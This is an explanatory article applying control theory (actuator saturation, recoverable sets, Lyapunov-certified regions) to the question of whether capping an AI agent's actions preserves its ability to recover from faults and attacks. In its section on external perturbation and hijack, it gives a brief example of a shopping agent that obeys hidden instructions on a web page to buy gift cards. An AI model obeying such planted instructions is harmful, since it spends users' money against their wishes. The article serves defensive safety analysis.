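# Does limiting the size of an AI agent's actions preserve its ability to recover from an attack?

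## What it means to cap an agent's actions and to recover

Control theory studies how to steer a system by repeatedly observing it and acting on it. Real controllers act with limited strength, because a motor has a maximum torque and a rudder has a maximum angle. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a learned model chooses actions such as clicks, payments or database edits) impose similar limits on purpose, so that a mistaken or manipulated agent does less damage with each step. But the same limits apply to the actions the agent needs to repair damage. In a system where errors grow by themselves, an agent with limited actions can undo them only up to a certain size.

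One example is the pendulum in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* (Gross, Maywald and colleagues, 2022), a rigid arm 0.45 metres long, weighted with 0.676 kilograms, that a motor at its axis had to balance upright. Gravity pulls hardest when the arm is horizontal, with a torque of 2.98 newton metres. The motor could deliver 6 newton metres, but the experimenters limited it to 1.49, half of gravity's maximum. Since gravity's torque grows with the sine of the angle from upright, it matches the motor's limit at 30 degrees. The motor can therefore push the arm back up from rest at 20 degrees, but from rest at 40 degrees the arm falls, whatever torque the controller applies within the limit.

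Suppose that an AI agent maintains a database in which a faulty synchronisation job copies every wrong record once per cycle, doubling their number. After each doubling, the agent may repair up to 100 records. If there are 50 wrong records at the start, they become 100 and the agent clears them in one cycle. Clearing 75 takes two cycles, and clearing 87 takes three. If there are 100 at the start, the agent repairs 100 of 200 each cycle, so 100 always remain. With 101 or more, the number grows every cycle. If the agent's developers allow it only two cycles of repair, it cannot clear even 80 wrong records.

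### The loop and its regions

The plant is whatever the agent acts on, such as the pendulum, the database, a website or a shopping cart. Its state is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment in enough detail to determine what a given action will do next. Examples include the angle and angular speed of the pendulum's arm, and the number of wrong records in the database. The policy, which control engineers call the controller, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Policy and plant form a feedback loop because each action changes the next observation.

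```
                                    w
                                    |
                                    v
policy -- u --> cap -- sat(u) --> plant --> state x
  ^                                            |
  |                                            |
  +--------------- observation ----------------+
```

In the diagram u is the action that the policy requests and w is any push from outside. The cap, written ū, cuts an oversized request down to the limit, which engineers call saturation:

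sat(u) = ū if u > ū; −ū if u < −ū; u otherwise.

Many policies do not account for this cut. Gross and colleagues used a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller whose requested action is a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights that minimise a combined penalty on error and effort. Its derivation assumes unlimited torque, so a proof about the requested action may fail for the applied one. The review *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) says a guarantee should state the limits on magnitude and rate, how long saturation may last, and whether it covers the requested or the applied action.

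The safe set contains the states in which nothing unacceptable has happened and to which the agent should return. For the database that could be a count of zero or, for a more tolerant owner, any count below ten. The recoverable set contains every state from which some sequence of permitted actions leads back to safety:

{x₀ : actions u₀, u₁, … between −ū and ū exist that bring the state from x₀ back to the safe set}.

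For linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, this region is usually called the null controllable region. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) uses it as a benchmark for the region that one particular generator controller achieves.

That narrower region, called the region of attraction, contains the states from which one given policy returns to safety. If the database agent repairs only 40 records per cycle when it is allowed to repair 100, it recovers from counts below 40, but the recoverable set still includes counts up to 99.

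Simulating every starting state to find this region is impossible, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V of the state whose steady decrease proves that the state returns to its target. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a one-line example. Let the state x change at the rate −x + x³ and take V = x²/2. Then V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. Every state in that interval must therefore slide down to zero, and the interval is a certified region, a set proved to lie inside the region of attraction. Here the two coincide. If the coefficient of x³ may be anything up to 1.5, the same proof covers only states within about 0.82 of zero. The general relation is

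certified region ⊆ region of attraction ⊆ recoverable set.

For the pendulum, Gross and colleagues mapped the actual region of attraction with 100,000 simulated starts per setting, which took about five hours each time. Their formula-based estimate took about a millisecond to set up, and in 570 runs on the physical arm the regulator righted it from every recorded state inside the estimate. That is good evidence but not proof, because the formula relies on a rule of thumb about where the linear approximation holds. In *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues built a Lyapunov function for the same pendulum from its energy and the regulator's cost, which gave a larger region than the standard quadratic choice. They call the region certified, but their algorithm looks for violations at randomly sampled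 states and can miss one, so the certificate is weaker than Tedrake's algebraic one.

### Four limits that share a name

People who speak of capping an agent may have any of four restrictions in mind.

| Limit | In symbols | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one action (the cap) | −ū ≤ u ≤ ū at every step | at most 100 repairs per cycle |
| Rate of change | u changes by at most r per step | at most 10 more repairs than in the last cycle |
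| Total (the action budget) | sizes of all actions add up to at most B | at most 5,000 repairs in all |
| Permitted actions | u comes from a fixed list | may edit records, may not stop the synchronisation job |

The classical theorems mostly concern the size of a single action. *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback* (Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour, 2016) starts from the central one, which gives the exact conditions under which a size limit preserves the ability to recover. A linear system can return from every state under bounded control if and only if unlimited control could stabilise it and it has no runaway modes, meaning motions that grow exponentially without control. When these conditions hold, the level of the cap does not matter. Laporte and colleagues extend the result to limits on how fast the control changes, and on how fast that rate itself changes,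 again for systems without runaway modes. They also remark that the literature has far fewer results on rate limits than on size limits.

The theorem does not carry over to a budget, which limits the total number of repairs. Suppose the database's faulty job is switched off, so that errors no longer multiply, and 10,000 records are wrong. At 100 repairs per cycle the agent finishes in 100 cycles, and a cap of 10 per cycle would only make it slower. With a budget of 5,000 repairs, half the errors are never fixed. *Relations among Open-loop Control Ability, Control Strategy Space and Closed-loop Performance* (Zhao, 2020) distinguishes limits on the size of each action, on total fuel (the sum of the action sizes) and on total energy (the sum of their squares). The controllable region is a solid with parallel faces under a size limit, a rhomboid under a fuel limit and an ellipsoid under an energy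 limit. Zhao analyzes only the size limit and lists, among its properties, that the region of a controllable linear system grows strictly with every additional step, which is relevant to agents with a maximum number of tool calls.

A list of permitted actions mainly limits which kinds of action an agent can take. A car without steering can reach only the points straight ahead or behind, however strong its engine. If the database agent may stop the synchronisation job, it can recover from any number of wrong records; if it may not, the threshold of 100 applies again. Removing the "stop" command as too dangerous therefore changes the recoverable set far more than lowering the repair limit from 100 to 90.

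"Size" is also hard to define for language-model agents. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) model an agent's action as a string of tokens up to a maximum length. That limits the text but not its effect, since a very short command can delete a database table. The theorems are informative only if ū limits the action's effect on the plant, in dollars, records or newton metres.

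### Harm, the existence of a way back, and the policy that must find it

A cap directly limits how much harm one action can do, provided that it measures the action's effects. Even then, a smaller cap is not always safer. The tightest possible cap is refusal to act, and Pandya and colleagues point out that a driving agent that refuses to steer while approaching an obstacle at speed causes the crash through inaction.

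Whether recovery is possible depends on the plant and the limits, not on the policy. Aoustin and Formal'skii (2010), in *Ball on a Beam*, studied a motor that tilts a beam to keep a rolling ball near its centre. With the voltage limited to 19 volts, a ball at rest on a level beam is recoverable up to 6.8 centimetres from the centre, where its weight balances the motor's full torque. For the linear approximation, they proved that their policy recovers from every recoverable state, so its region of attraction is as large as possible. In simulations of the full nonlinear equations, the policy failed from 6.8 centimetres outwards. They believe that no permitted control would succeed there, but say that this belief rests on numerical studies and physical feeling. They are right to be cautious, because showing that recovery is impossible takes an argument about all policies, and a failed run tests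 only one.

The pendulum shows that the two can differ widely. Gross and colleagues started the arm hanging straight down, under the same limit of 1.49 newton metres. A second policy swung the arm back and forth to build up energy. After about 1.45 seconds, the arm was 75 degrees from upright and moving towards the top at 4.4 radians per second. The regulator then took over and raised it. If the arm had been at rest at that angle, it would have fallen. Recovery was therefore possible from the start, but it required a policy that swung the arm through the bottom. If there had been a shelf under the pendulum that the arm must not hit, that route would have been outside the safe set, and the recoverable set would have been smaller even with the same motor.

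A cap can also remove much of a policy's ability to recover while leaving its ordinary behaviour intact. *Central pivot point control of a body-attached spring-mass runner* (2026) reports simulations of a runner started from a grid of heights and speeds, with and without a hip-torque limit of 300 newton metres and a friction limit. Among starts from at least 1.05 metres, the runner settled back into its gait in 58 per cent of cases when it began upright, with or without the limits. When it began with its body pitching at 100 degrees per second, the limits reduced the share from 65 to 38 per cent. Tests from calm starts would not have revealed this loss. These results are regions of attraction for a single policy, and a policy designed around the limits might regain some of the difference.

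### Where the learned model sits in the loop

There are two ways to lay this theory over an AI agent, and the word "plant" changes its meaning between them.

In one, the learned policy is the controller and the world is the plant. Pandya and colleagues take this view. For a shopping assistant the state includes the user's bank balance, the observation is the HTML of a web page, and failure means a balance below the monthly cost of living. They define a margin ℓ, the signed distance to failure, and a value

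V(z) = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest margin ℓ that ever occurs from z onwards,

where z is the agent's internal summary of what it has seen and done. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. (This V is a different object from a Lyapunov function.) They call the states with V ≥ 0 the maximal safe set, which in the terms used here is a strict kind of recoverable set: the agent must never fail at all, whereas a recoverable state may lie outside safety for a while. In practice they approximate V by reinforcement learning, alongside a fallback policy that takes over near danger and pursues nothing except safety. A low learned value may therefore reflect a poorly trained fallback and not a hopeless state.

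*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach and treats agency as authority over parts of the control loop, from its parameters to the choice of tools. In that framework, an agent that selects among strategies makes the loop switch between behaviours, and reasoning and tool use add delay. Delay makes recovery harder when errors grow. If the database agent waits one cycle before its first repair, the errors double and the threshold falls from 100 to 50.

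In the other mapping, the learned model is the plant, the system being controlled. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation this way. The state is the text so far, the control input is the user's prompt, and the quantity to steer is some measurable property of the reply, such as its formality. The reachable set is then the set of property values that some sequence of prompts can produce. Because they have no equations for the model, they estimate this set by sampling, and they prove how many samples are enough. With ten categories of reply, their formula shows that 104 samples are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every category that comes up at least 5 per cent of the time. They found that models often could not be steered reliably even on simple tasks. The guarantee is weak for security because it doesn't cover replies that are rare under the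 prompts sampled, and an attacker searches for the rare prompt that works.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov et al., 2026) surveys work in both directions. Some papers place the boundary between controller and plant elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) treats the harness as the controller. The harness is the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and checks its output. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) treats the frozen model as the plant and has an outer program choose among 729 configurations of prompt, memory, step budget and other settings.

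Researchers use the word "stable" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases, so an agent stuck at a fixed distance counts as stable. Paul calls training stable if average reward does not fall as it goes on, and in a trial of 240 episodes, three of the four training runs drifted slightly downwards. Neither definition implies that the agent returns to safety, which a strictly decreasing Lyapunov function proves.

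What a cap limits depends on whether the plant is the world or the model. If it is the world, the cap limits the input the controller can apply, as in the theorems. If it is the model, a cap on the agent's actions limits the plant's output but not the prompts that act on it. The theorems about weak controllers then apply to whoever is trying to return the model to its intended behavior, such as a harness that may insert only one short correction per turn.

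### External perturbation and hijack

A misleading web page can harm a shopping agent's user in two ways. Suppose the agent may spend at most 50 dollars per transaction. A script on the page might start a 400-dollar subscription on the user's stored card. This is an external perturbation, shown as w in the diagram. It changes the plant without passing through the agent's actions, so the cap does not limit it. If the cap also applies to cancellations, it prevents the agent from undoing the charge. The page might instead contain a hidden instruction for shopping assistants to buy gift cards, which the agent obeys. This is a hijack, an attack that makes the agent misuse its own actions, so the cap also limits the attacker to 50 dollars per purchase. A false price that leads the agent into a bad purchase is also a hijack, because the damage passes through the agent's own action.

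Some published models treat an agent's errors as an outside disturbance. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) does this for language models and relies on theorems by which a bounded disturbance leads to a bounded state. A cap does bound the error, because if the right action and the actual one both lie between −ū and ū, they differ by at most 2ū. But an error of that size turns the strongest possible correction into an equally strong push the wrong way.

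In the doubling database, lowering the cap makes it harder to recover from an outside fault and no easier to recover from a hijack. If an outside fault spoils 60 records, the agent can recover with a cap of 100 repairs per cycle but not with a cap of 50. Now suppose the agent is hijacked for one cycle, starting from a clean database, and spoils as many records as the cap allows. At a cap of 100, it leaves 100 wrong records, which is the threshold at which it can no longer recover. At a cap of 50, it leaves 50 wrong records, but the threshold also falls to 50. The lower cap halves the number of wrong records after that cycle, but the agent still cannot recover. If wrong records grew by half each cycle instead of doubling, the agent could recover from one hijacked cycle but not from two in a row, at either cap.

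## How the recoverable set shrinks in a single linear system

Suppose that the errors in the database no longer double once per cycle but spread continuously. Let x be the number of wrong records, in thousands. It changes at the rate

x′ = ax + bu + d,

where a > 0 is the rate at which errors spread, u is the agent's action, b > 0 is the effect of one unit of action and d is a push from outside. The cap keeps u between −ū and ū, and the push never exceeds D in either direction. In the examples below a = 0.5 per hour, b = 1 and D = 0.5, so 1,000 wrong records produce new ones at a rate of 500 per hour, and an outside fault adds up to 500 more. Repairs are negative values of u.

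When x is positive, the agent can do no better than u = −ū, and the push can do no worse than d = D. The count then changes at the rate ax − bū + D, which is negative exactly when

x < (bū − D)/a.

Below this limit, the count falls, and it falls faster as fewer errors remain to spread. At the limit, it stays constant. Above the limit, the excess grows in proportion to exp(at), whatever the agent does. The same argument applies to negative x with the signs reversed, so an agent can be sure of recovering only if |x| < (bū − D)/a.

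With a cap of 2,000 repairs per hour, the limit is 3,000 wrong records. With a cap of 1,000 repairs per hour, it is 1,000 records. Halving the cap removes two-thirds of the recoverable set because the first 500 repairs each hour only cancel the outside fault, which leaves 500 repairs to counter the spread instead of 1,500. At a cap of 500, no repairs are left to counter the spread, and no backlog is safely recoverable.

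After a cap is lowered, a policy that used to work may fail even from starting points where a different policy could still recover. Suppose that the agent requests 0.8 repairs per hour for each wrong record while the fault keeps adding 500 wrong records per hour. Under the cap of 2,000, the count settles at about 1,670 from any start below 3,000. Under the cap of 1,000, it grows without end from every start, including a clean database. The agent requests too few repairs while the count is low, and its requests reach the cap only at 1,250 wrong records. By then the count has passed 1,000, the limit above which even repairs at the full cap cannot reduce it. An agent that requests two repairs per hour for each wrong record would hold the count near 330 under either cap. In general, the policy u = −kx withstands a constant push D only if k > aū/(bū − D), and this minimum rises from 0.67 to 1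 when the cap falls from 2 to 1. Lowering a cap may therefore require a policy that requests more repairs per wrong record.

### Acting late

If nobody notices a displacement k for a time T, it grows to k·exp(aT) before the first corrective action. Without an outside push, recovery then requires

k·exp(aT) < bū/a.

Under the cap of 2,000, the agent can clear anything below 4,000 wrong records if it starts at once, but only about 1,470 if it starts two hours late. An outside push that continues during the delay reduces the largest recoverable displacement further, to (bū/a)·exp(−aT) − D/a. That is about 470 records for a two-hour delay and zero for a delay of 2.8 hours, when even a database that was clean at the start of the fault can no longer be repaired. Under the cap of 1,000, the limit reaches zero after 1.4 hours.

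Solving the first inequality for T gives T < (1/a)·ln(bū/(ak)). Because the cap is inside the logarithm, doubling it adds ln 2/a to the time limit, here 1.4 hours, regardless of the size of the fault. In a plant whose errors grow ten times faster, doubling the cap would add about eight minutes. A generous cap therefore does little to help an agent whose monitoring is slow if errors in the plant grow quickly.

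### Adding a budget

Now give the agent a budget of B repairs in all, and take D = 0 for the moment. A repair made at time t is worth less than one made at the start, because by then each original error has multiplied by exp(at). It cancels only exp(−at) of an original error. If v(t) is the repair rate, the agent can clear a starting count x₀ only if

x₀ = b ∫ v(t)·exp(−at) dt, with v between 0 and ū and ∫ v dt ≤ B.

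The weight exp(−at) is largest at the start, so the best plan is to work at full strength from the first moment until the budget runs out at time B/ū. Carrying out the integral gives the largest recoverable count:

(bū/a)·(1 − exp(−aB/ū)).

The table gives this limit in thousands of wrong records.

| Budget B (thousand repairs) | Cap of 1,000 per hour | Cap of 2,000 per hour | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
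| 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.53 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 3.67 | 10 |
| no budget limit | 2 | 4 | no limit |

The cap makes little difference when the budget is small, because the agent uses the whole budget within about the first hour. When the budget is large, the cap almost entirely determines how many records the agent can clear. Under a cap of 1,000, raising the budget from 4,000 to 10,000 repairs adds only 260 records.

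A disturbance that never stops exhausts any finite budget. If 500 new errors enter the database every hour, the agent must make 500 repairs per hour to keep it clean, and more to hold the count at any higher level, because those errors spread too. A budget of 4,000 repairs therefore lasts at most eight hours. After that, the count grows exponentially, however high the cap. A plant whose state can also be negative has an unstable balance at x = −D/a, where its own drift exactly cancels a constant push of D. Holding the state there uses none of the budget, but the first change in the push sends the state away. For an agent under steady attack, a budget per hour is thus much safer than a budget per episode.

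### Why growing modes decide the matter

Most plants have more than one state variable. A linear plant follows x′ = Ax + Gu, where x and u are now lists of numbers and A and G are matrices. Its motion is a combination of modes, which are patterns that grow, decay or persist, each at its own rate. The eigenvalues of A give these rates, and a mode grows exponentially when its eigenvalue has a positive real part. The plant is controllable if actions of unlimited size could move it from any state to any other.

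For a controllable plant, Laporte and colleagues' starting condition reduces to the plant having no exponentially growing modes. Sontag's *Mathematical Control Theory* (1998) reaches the same condition by asking which states a capped controller can reach from zero. Reversing time turns a path from x to zero into a path from zero to x, so the recoverable set of a plant is the set that the reversed plant can reach from zero. Reversal also turns growth into decay. Run backwards, the scalar plant above decays at the rate a, and a capped action can never push it past bū/a, where the decay cancels the largest push the cap allows.

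A capped controller can move the state any distance along a mode that does not decay in the reversed plant. It produces a small displacement, lets the plant run (through a full turn, if the mode oscillates), and adds the same displacement again. Because the earlier displacements do not shrink, the total after a thousand repetitions is at least a thousand times the first one. In a decaying mode the earlier displacements fade, and Sontag shows that their sum stays below a fixed bound. The reachable set is therefore what he calls a "thickened linear subspace", a region of bounded width around a line, plane or larger flat space that extends without end. In the original plant, this means the recoverable set has bounded width along the growing modes and no limit along the others.

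*Estimation of the domain of attraction for saturated discrete-time systems* (Alamo, Cepeda and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two state variables, one that grows without control and one that decays. The first grows by 20 per cent per step, and full-strength action changes it by 2 per step. At a value of 10 the growth is also 2, so no policy can recover from 10 or beyond. The second halves at each step if left alone. Earlier researchers had certified that a controller recovers from any state in a square with both variables below 10. The region that Alamo and colleagues computed for the same controller still ends at 10 in the first variable, but their plot of it extends to about a billion in the second.

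The same division holds for plants with infinitely many modes. Mironchenko, Prieur and Wirth (2021), in *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls*, studied a rod in which heat spreads while a reaction generates more of it. Diffusion damps all but finitely many of the temperature patterns. They proved that if a capped controller can return the growing patterns to equilibrium from some region, it can return the whole rod from there too, however large the decaying patterns are at the start. Whether a cap is dangerous for a complicated plant therefore depends less on the number of state variables than on whether any disturbance grows if left uncorrected.

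### Recovery without growing modes can be slow

Even when suitable actions exist, the agent needs a policy that finds them. *Nonlinear output feedback design for linear systems with saturating controls* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1990) shows that a smooth feedback policy under a cap can stabilise any linear plant that capped actions can steer to rest, if the measurements reveal enough of the state. *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994) gives two explicit constructions that work from every starting state. One is a cascade of linear maps and saturations, and the other has the form of a neural network with one hidden layer. Their conditions are slightly weaker than controllability, because a mode that decays by itself needs no control.

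The policies have to be nonlinear in general. A chain of integrators is a plant in which the action changes the last variable, that variable changes the one before it, and so on, as force changes speed and speed changes position. None of its modes grows exponentially. Teel constructed a bounded policy that recovers from every state of such a chain in *Stabilization and tracking for multiple integrators*. No linear policy with capped output can do this for chains of three or more integrators.

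Linear policies can still achieve semi-global stabilization, which is almost as useful. The designer picks a bounded set of starting states, as large as desired, and then chooses a policy that recovers from all of them. The usual method is to keep the gain low. For the plant x′ = bu, the policy u = −kx stays within the cap as long as |x| ≤ ū/k, so for any bounded set of starting states, the policy recovers without saturating if k is small enough. Wang (2010) traces this method back through Sontag, Sussmann and Yang to Fuller, and describes a later refinement for global recovery in which the gain rises as the state approaches its target.

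The price is time. Xie and Zhou (2026), in *Semi-Global Exact Prescribed-Time Stabilization of Linear Systems*, calculate it exactly for the plant x′ = −αx + u with a cap of 1. The shortest time that suffices for every start within a distance R of zero is

(1/α)·ln(1 + αR) if α > 0, and R if α = 0.

Their formula covers plants that decay or stand still. For a plant that grows at rate a, the same calculation gives −(1/a)·ln(1 − aR), which is finite only for R < 1/a. If the cap is ū instead of 1, R/ū replaces R. The next table compares the three kinds of plant.

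| Plant | Starting distance | Time at a cap of 1 | Time at a cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| decays at rate 0.5 | 100 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| neither grows nor decays | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| grows at rate 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| grows at rate 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 | never |

Xie and Zhou also prove that a capped policy can bring a linear plant back from every bounded set of starting states by some finite deadline, and by any longer one, if and only if the plant is controllable and has no exponentially growing mode. Earlier work had proved this only for plants in which no mode decayed either. Xie and Zhou's policy starts with a gain low enough for the capped controller to handle the whole starting set, then raises it steadily as the deadline approaches. For plants with several variables, they give a deadline that is long enough but do not find the shortest one. If an agent has a maximum number of steps,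 a lower cap can therefore make recovery impossible even in a plant where every state is recoverable in principle.

Limited space can shrink the recoverable set, just as limited time can. A cart on a frictionless track, whose motor can accelerate it by at most ū, has no exponentially growing mode. Starting from rest 100 metres from its mark, it needs at least 20 seconds to return and stop there if ū is 1 metre per second squared, and 28 seconds if ū is half that. But if it is rolling away from the mark at 10 metres per second, it travels at least another 50 metres before it stops, or 100 metres under the halved cap. If there is a wall 70 metres ahead, the cart can stop before the wall under the full cap but not under the halved one, so halving the cap removes this state from the recoverable set. The theorem that every state is recoverable applies only when there is no limit on how far the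 system can travel on the way back.

### Covering the recoverable set when a mode grows

When a system has a growing mode, a policy's region of attraction can be at most as large as the recoverable set. Wu, Lin and Zheng note in *Output Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems with Actuator Saturation* that linear feedback in general cannot reach this limit. For plants with at most two exponentially growing modes, Hu and Lin (2001) established semi-global stabilization on the recoverable set in *Stabilization on NullControllable Region*. This means that for any closed and bounded part of the recoverable set, however close to its edge, some policy recovers from all of it. For a plant with one growing and one decaying mode, Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues, in *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, gave a simple continuous nonlinear policy whose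 region of attraction is the entire recoverable set and which still lets the designer choose the behaviour near the target.

If a plant has exactly two modes, both growing, an engineer can find the exact region of attraction of a given linear policy. Hu, Lin and Qiu (2001), in *Stabilization of exponentially unstable linear systems with saturating actuators*, proved that the region's boundary is a closed loop that every path approaches when time runs backwards. The engineer can therefore trace the boundary by simulating the system in reverse from a point near the target.

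Low gain is much less appealing when a mode grows, because it makes unstable plants overly sensitive, as Braslavsky and Middleton point out in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*. In the scalar plant with a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the policy u = −0.55x works in theory, but if errors actually spread at a rate of 0.6, it fails from every starting state. In a plant that decays by itself, the same misjudgement would only change the speed of recovery. Braslavsky and Middleton instead propose using a controller that returns the state as fast as possible when it is far from the target and an ordinary linear controller when it is near, with a margin between the switching thresholds to prevent rapid alternation.

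*Robust stabilization of exponentially unstable linear systems with saturating actuators* (Hu and Lin, 1999) constructs linear policies that bring the state from any closed and bounded part of the recoverable set to within any desired distance of zero, despite a disturbance with an arbitrarily large bound. This result is compatible with the scalar formula only if the disturbance enters before the cap. An error added to the agent's request passes through the same saturation as the request, so a policy can overcome it by requesting a larger action. The cap does not limit an error added directly to the plant. In the database, for example, no policy can overcome an outside fault that adds more errors per hour than the agent can repair.

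### How the region scales with the cap

For a fixed linear policy u = Kx and no disturbance, the effect of a lower cap follows from a change of units. The plant obeys

x′ = Ax + G·sat(Kx).

Measure the state in multiples of the cap, z = x/ū, and write sat₁ for saturation at a limit of 1. Cutting a number at ū is the same as dividing it by ū, cutting it at 1 and multiplying by ū again, so sat(Kx) = ū·sat₁(Kz). Dividing the whole equation by ū gives

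z′ = Az + G·sat₁(Kz).

The equation for z does not contain the cap, so whether z returns to zero depends only on where it starts. A state x therefore lies in the region of attraction under the cap ū exactly when x/ū lies in the region under a cap of 1. As the cap changes, the region keeps its shape and its width in every direction is proportional to ū. If the region is bounded, its volume is proportional to ū to the power n, where n is the number of state variables. Halving the cap then leaves a quarter of the region's area with two variables, a sixteenth of its volume with four and less than a thousandth with ten. The recoverable set scales in the same way, because dividing any permitted sequence of actions by ū gives a sequence permitted under a cap of 1.

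The volume is the right measure if faults scatter the state at random over a wide region in all n directions. If all plausible faults push along one direction, the chance of recovery depends on the width in that direction, which falls only in proportion to the cap. The volume would then overstate the harm of lowering the cap.

With a disturbance, the same substitution leaves an extra term d/ū in the equation for z. Lowering the cap therefore acts like strengthening the disturbance, and the region shrinks more than in proportion to the cap, as it did when the database's limit fell from 3,000 to 1,000. Proportional scaling also fails for nonlinear plants. The pendulum's motor can hold the arm 30 degrees from upright with half of gravity's maximum torque and could hold it at 90 degrees with the full torque, so doubling the cap triples the angle.

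### Certifying a region step by step

Exact regions are rarely available with more than two or three state variables, so engineers certify smaller ones. They usually choose a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P makes V positive everywhere except at zero. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. If V decreases at every state of the ellipsoid except zero, no path can leave it and all paths in it lead to zero. The task is then to show that

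V′ = 2xᵀP(Ax + G·sat(Kx))

is negative throughout the ellipsoid. Without the saturation this would be a routine test on one matrix. The saturation makes the formula change from place to place.

The convex-hull description gets around this with a second, fictitious policy Hx. The engineer picks H so gentle that Hx stays within the cap everywhere in the ellipsoid. With a single input, the applied action sat(Kx) then always lies between Kx and Hx. If the request Kx is within the cap, the applied action equals it. If the request exceeds the cap, the applied action is ū, which is smaller than Kx but at least as large as Hx, and the same holds in mirror image for negative requests. Since V′ depends linearly on the applied action, it is negative for everything between Kx and Hx if it is negative at both ends. One hard question about a saturating policy has become two easy ones about linear policies:

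(A + GK)ᵀP + P(A + GK) < 0 and (A + GH)ᵀP + P(A + GH) < 0,

where "< 0" means that the matrix makes xᵀ(…)x negative for every x other than zero. A further condition, HP⁻¹Hᵀ ≤ ū², ensures that Hx respects the cap inside the ellipsoid. After a change of variables all three become linear matrix inequalities, a type of constraint that standard software handles efficiently, and the software can search for the P and H that give the largest ellipsoid.

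In the scalar plant without a disturbance, the method can certify nearly the whole recoverable set. The gentle policy is −hx. It must stabilise the plant, which requires bh > a, and it must stay within the cap ū out to the edge r of the region, which requires hr ≤ ū. Together these conditions give r < bū/a, and the largest allowed r approaches this limit as h decreases towards a/b.

The sector description starts from the part of the request that the cap cuts off, q = Kx − sat(Kx). Wherever Hx respects the cap,

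q·(sat(Kx) − Hx) ≥ 0,

because q is zero when nothing is cut and otherwise has the same sign as the second factor (or that factor is zero). The engineer adds a positive multiple of this product to V′ and shows that the sum is negative for all x and q, not both zero. As the added term is never negative inside the ellipsoid, V′ must be negative there. The older form of the method, the circle criterion, in effect allows only gentle policies that are scaled-down copies of K. *An analysis and design method for linear systems subject to actuator saturation* introduced the freely chosen H, and *An analysis and design method for linear systems subject to actuator saturation* (2002) shows that the resulting condition is less conservative than the circle criterion.

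Some of the remaining loss comes from the ellipsoid's shape. Alamo and colleagues measured this loss by keeping the convex-hull description and replacing the ellipsoid with a region bounded by flat faces. They start from a small certified region and repeatedly add the states from which every action allowed by the description leads into the region found so far. Each intermediate region is valid, so the computation can stop at any time. For chains of two to five integrators with one input, the final regions were 28, 58, 112 and 190 per cent larger in volume than the ellipsoids. With two inputs, the gain rose from 26 to 404 per cent. The region for five integrators and two inputs took 288 inequalities to describe, which may be why engineers keep using ellipsoids. A chain of integrators has no growing mode, so each of these plants can recover from any state. The certified regions are bounded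 only because they concern one policy and one method of proof.

Another part of the loss comes from how saturation is described. Each input may be at either of its two ends, so m inputs require 2ᵐ matrix conditions, and V must decrease even for combinations of actions that the real policy would never produce at that state. Wu and colleagues report that the convex-hull description is not conservative for a single input. They also use it to improve the policy. Their controller receives only some combination of the state variables and estimates the rest. It tracks how much the cap reduces its commanded actions and adjusts its internal calculations accordingly. In their example, a plant with two growing modes and one measurement, the certified region covers a significant portion of the region an earlier policy achieved with full knowledge of the state.

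Designing a controller to enlarge its certified set can thus recover some of what a cap takes away. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* models a generator whose growing mode is an oscillation that doubles about every three seconds, with the damping signal capped at 0.05. In simulations of increasingly long short circuits, the generator survived faults of up to 0.081 seconds with a linear-quadratic regulator designed without regard to the cap. With a policy chosen to make the certified ellipsoid as large as possible, it survived faults of up to 0.109 seconds under the same cap. The certificates apply only to a linear approximation of the generator, but the simulations used the nonlinear equations, so the improvement of about a third does not depend on that approximation.

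## When the disturbance is an opponent

The limit of (bū − D)/a on wrong records already allows for the worst push within the bound D, so it holds whether the push comes from a fault or an opponent. An opponent becomes more dangerous than a fault when the plant has several state variables, because it can push wherever the controller is weakest. It may also push with actuators that the controller used to command. In 2021 a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters on the station pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, start from this incident and ask when the remaining actuators can still do their job, whatever the lost ones do.

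### When an adversary holds some of the actuators

They split the inputs of a linear plant into two groups:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u comes from the actuators that still obey the controller and w from those that do not. The lost actuators keep their full range, so the hostile input can be as large as the controller's own. A target is resiliently reachable if, for every signal w within that range, the controller has a permitted response that brings the state to the target in finite time. The plant is resilient if this holds for every start and every target. An AI agent would be in this position if an attacker controlled its bulk-import tool while its editing tool still worked normally.

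This is a game between two limited inputs, and such games are usually hard to solve. Hájek's duality theorem, from 1974, turns it into an ordinary control problem. Let BU be the set of pushes that the remaining actuators can produce, and define

Z = {z in BU : z − Cw is also in BU for every permitted w}.

Z is the set of pushes the controller can still make after reserving enough strength to cancel anything the attacker might do. According to the theorem, the controller can force the state to zero at time T against every w if and only if the undisturbed plant x′ = Ax + z, with z limited to Z, can reach zero at time T. The theorem also gives the controller's response, which is to choose u so that Bu = z − Cw. This cancels the attacker's push and leaves z.

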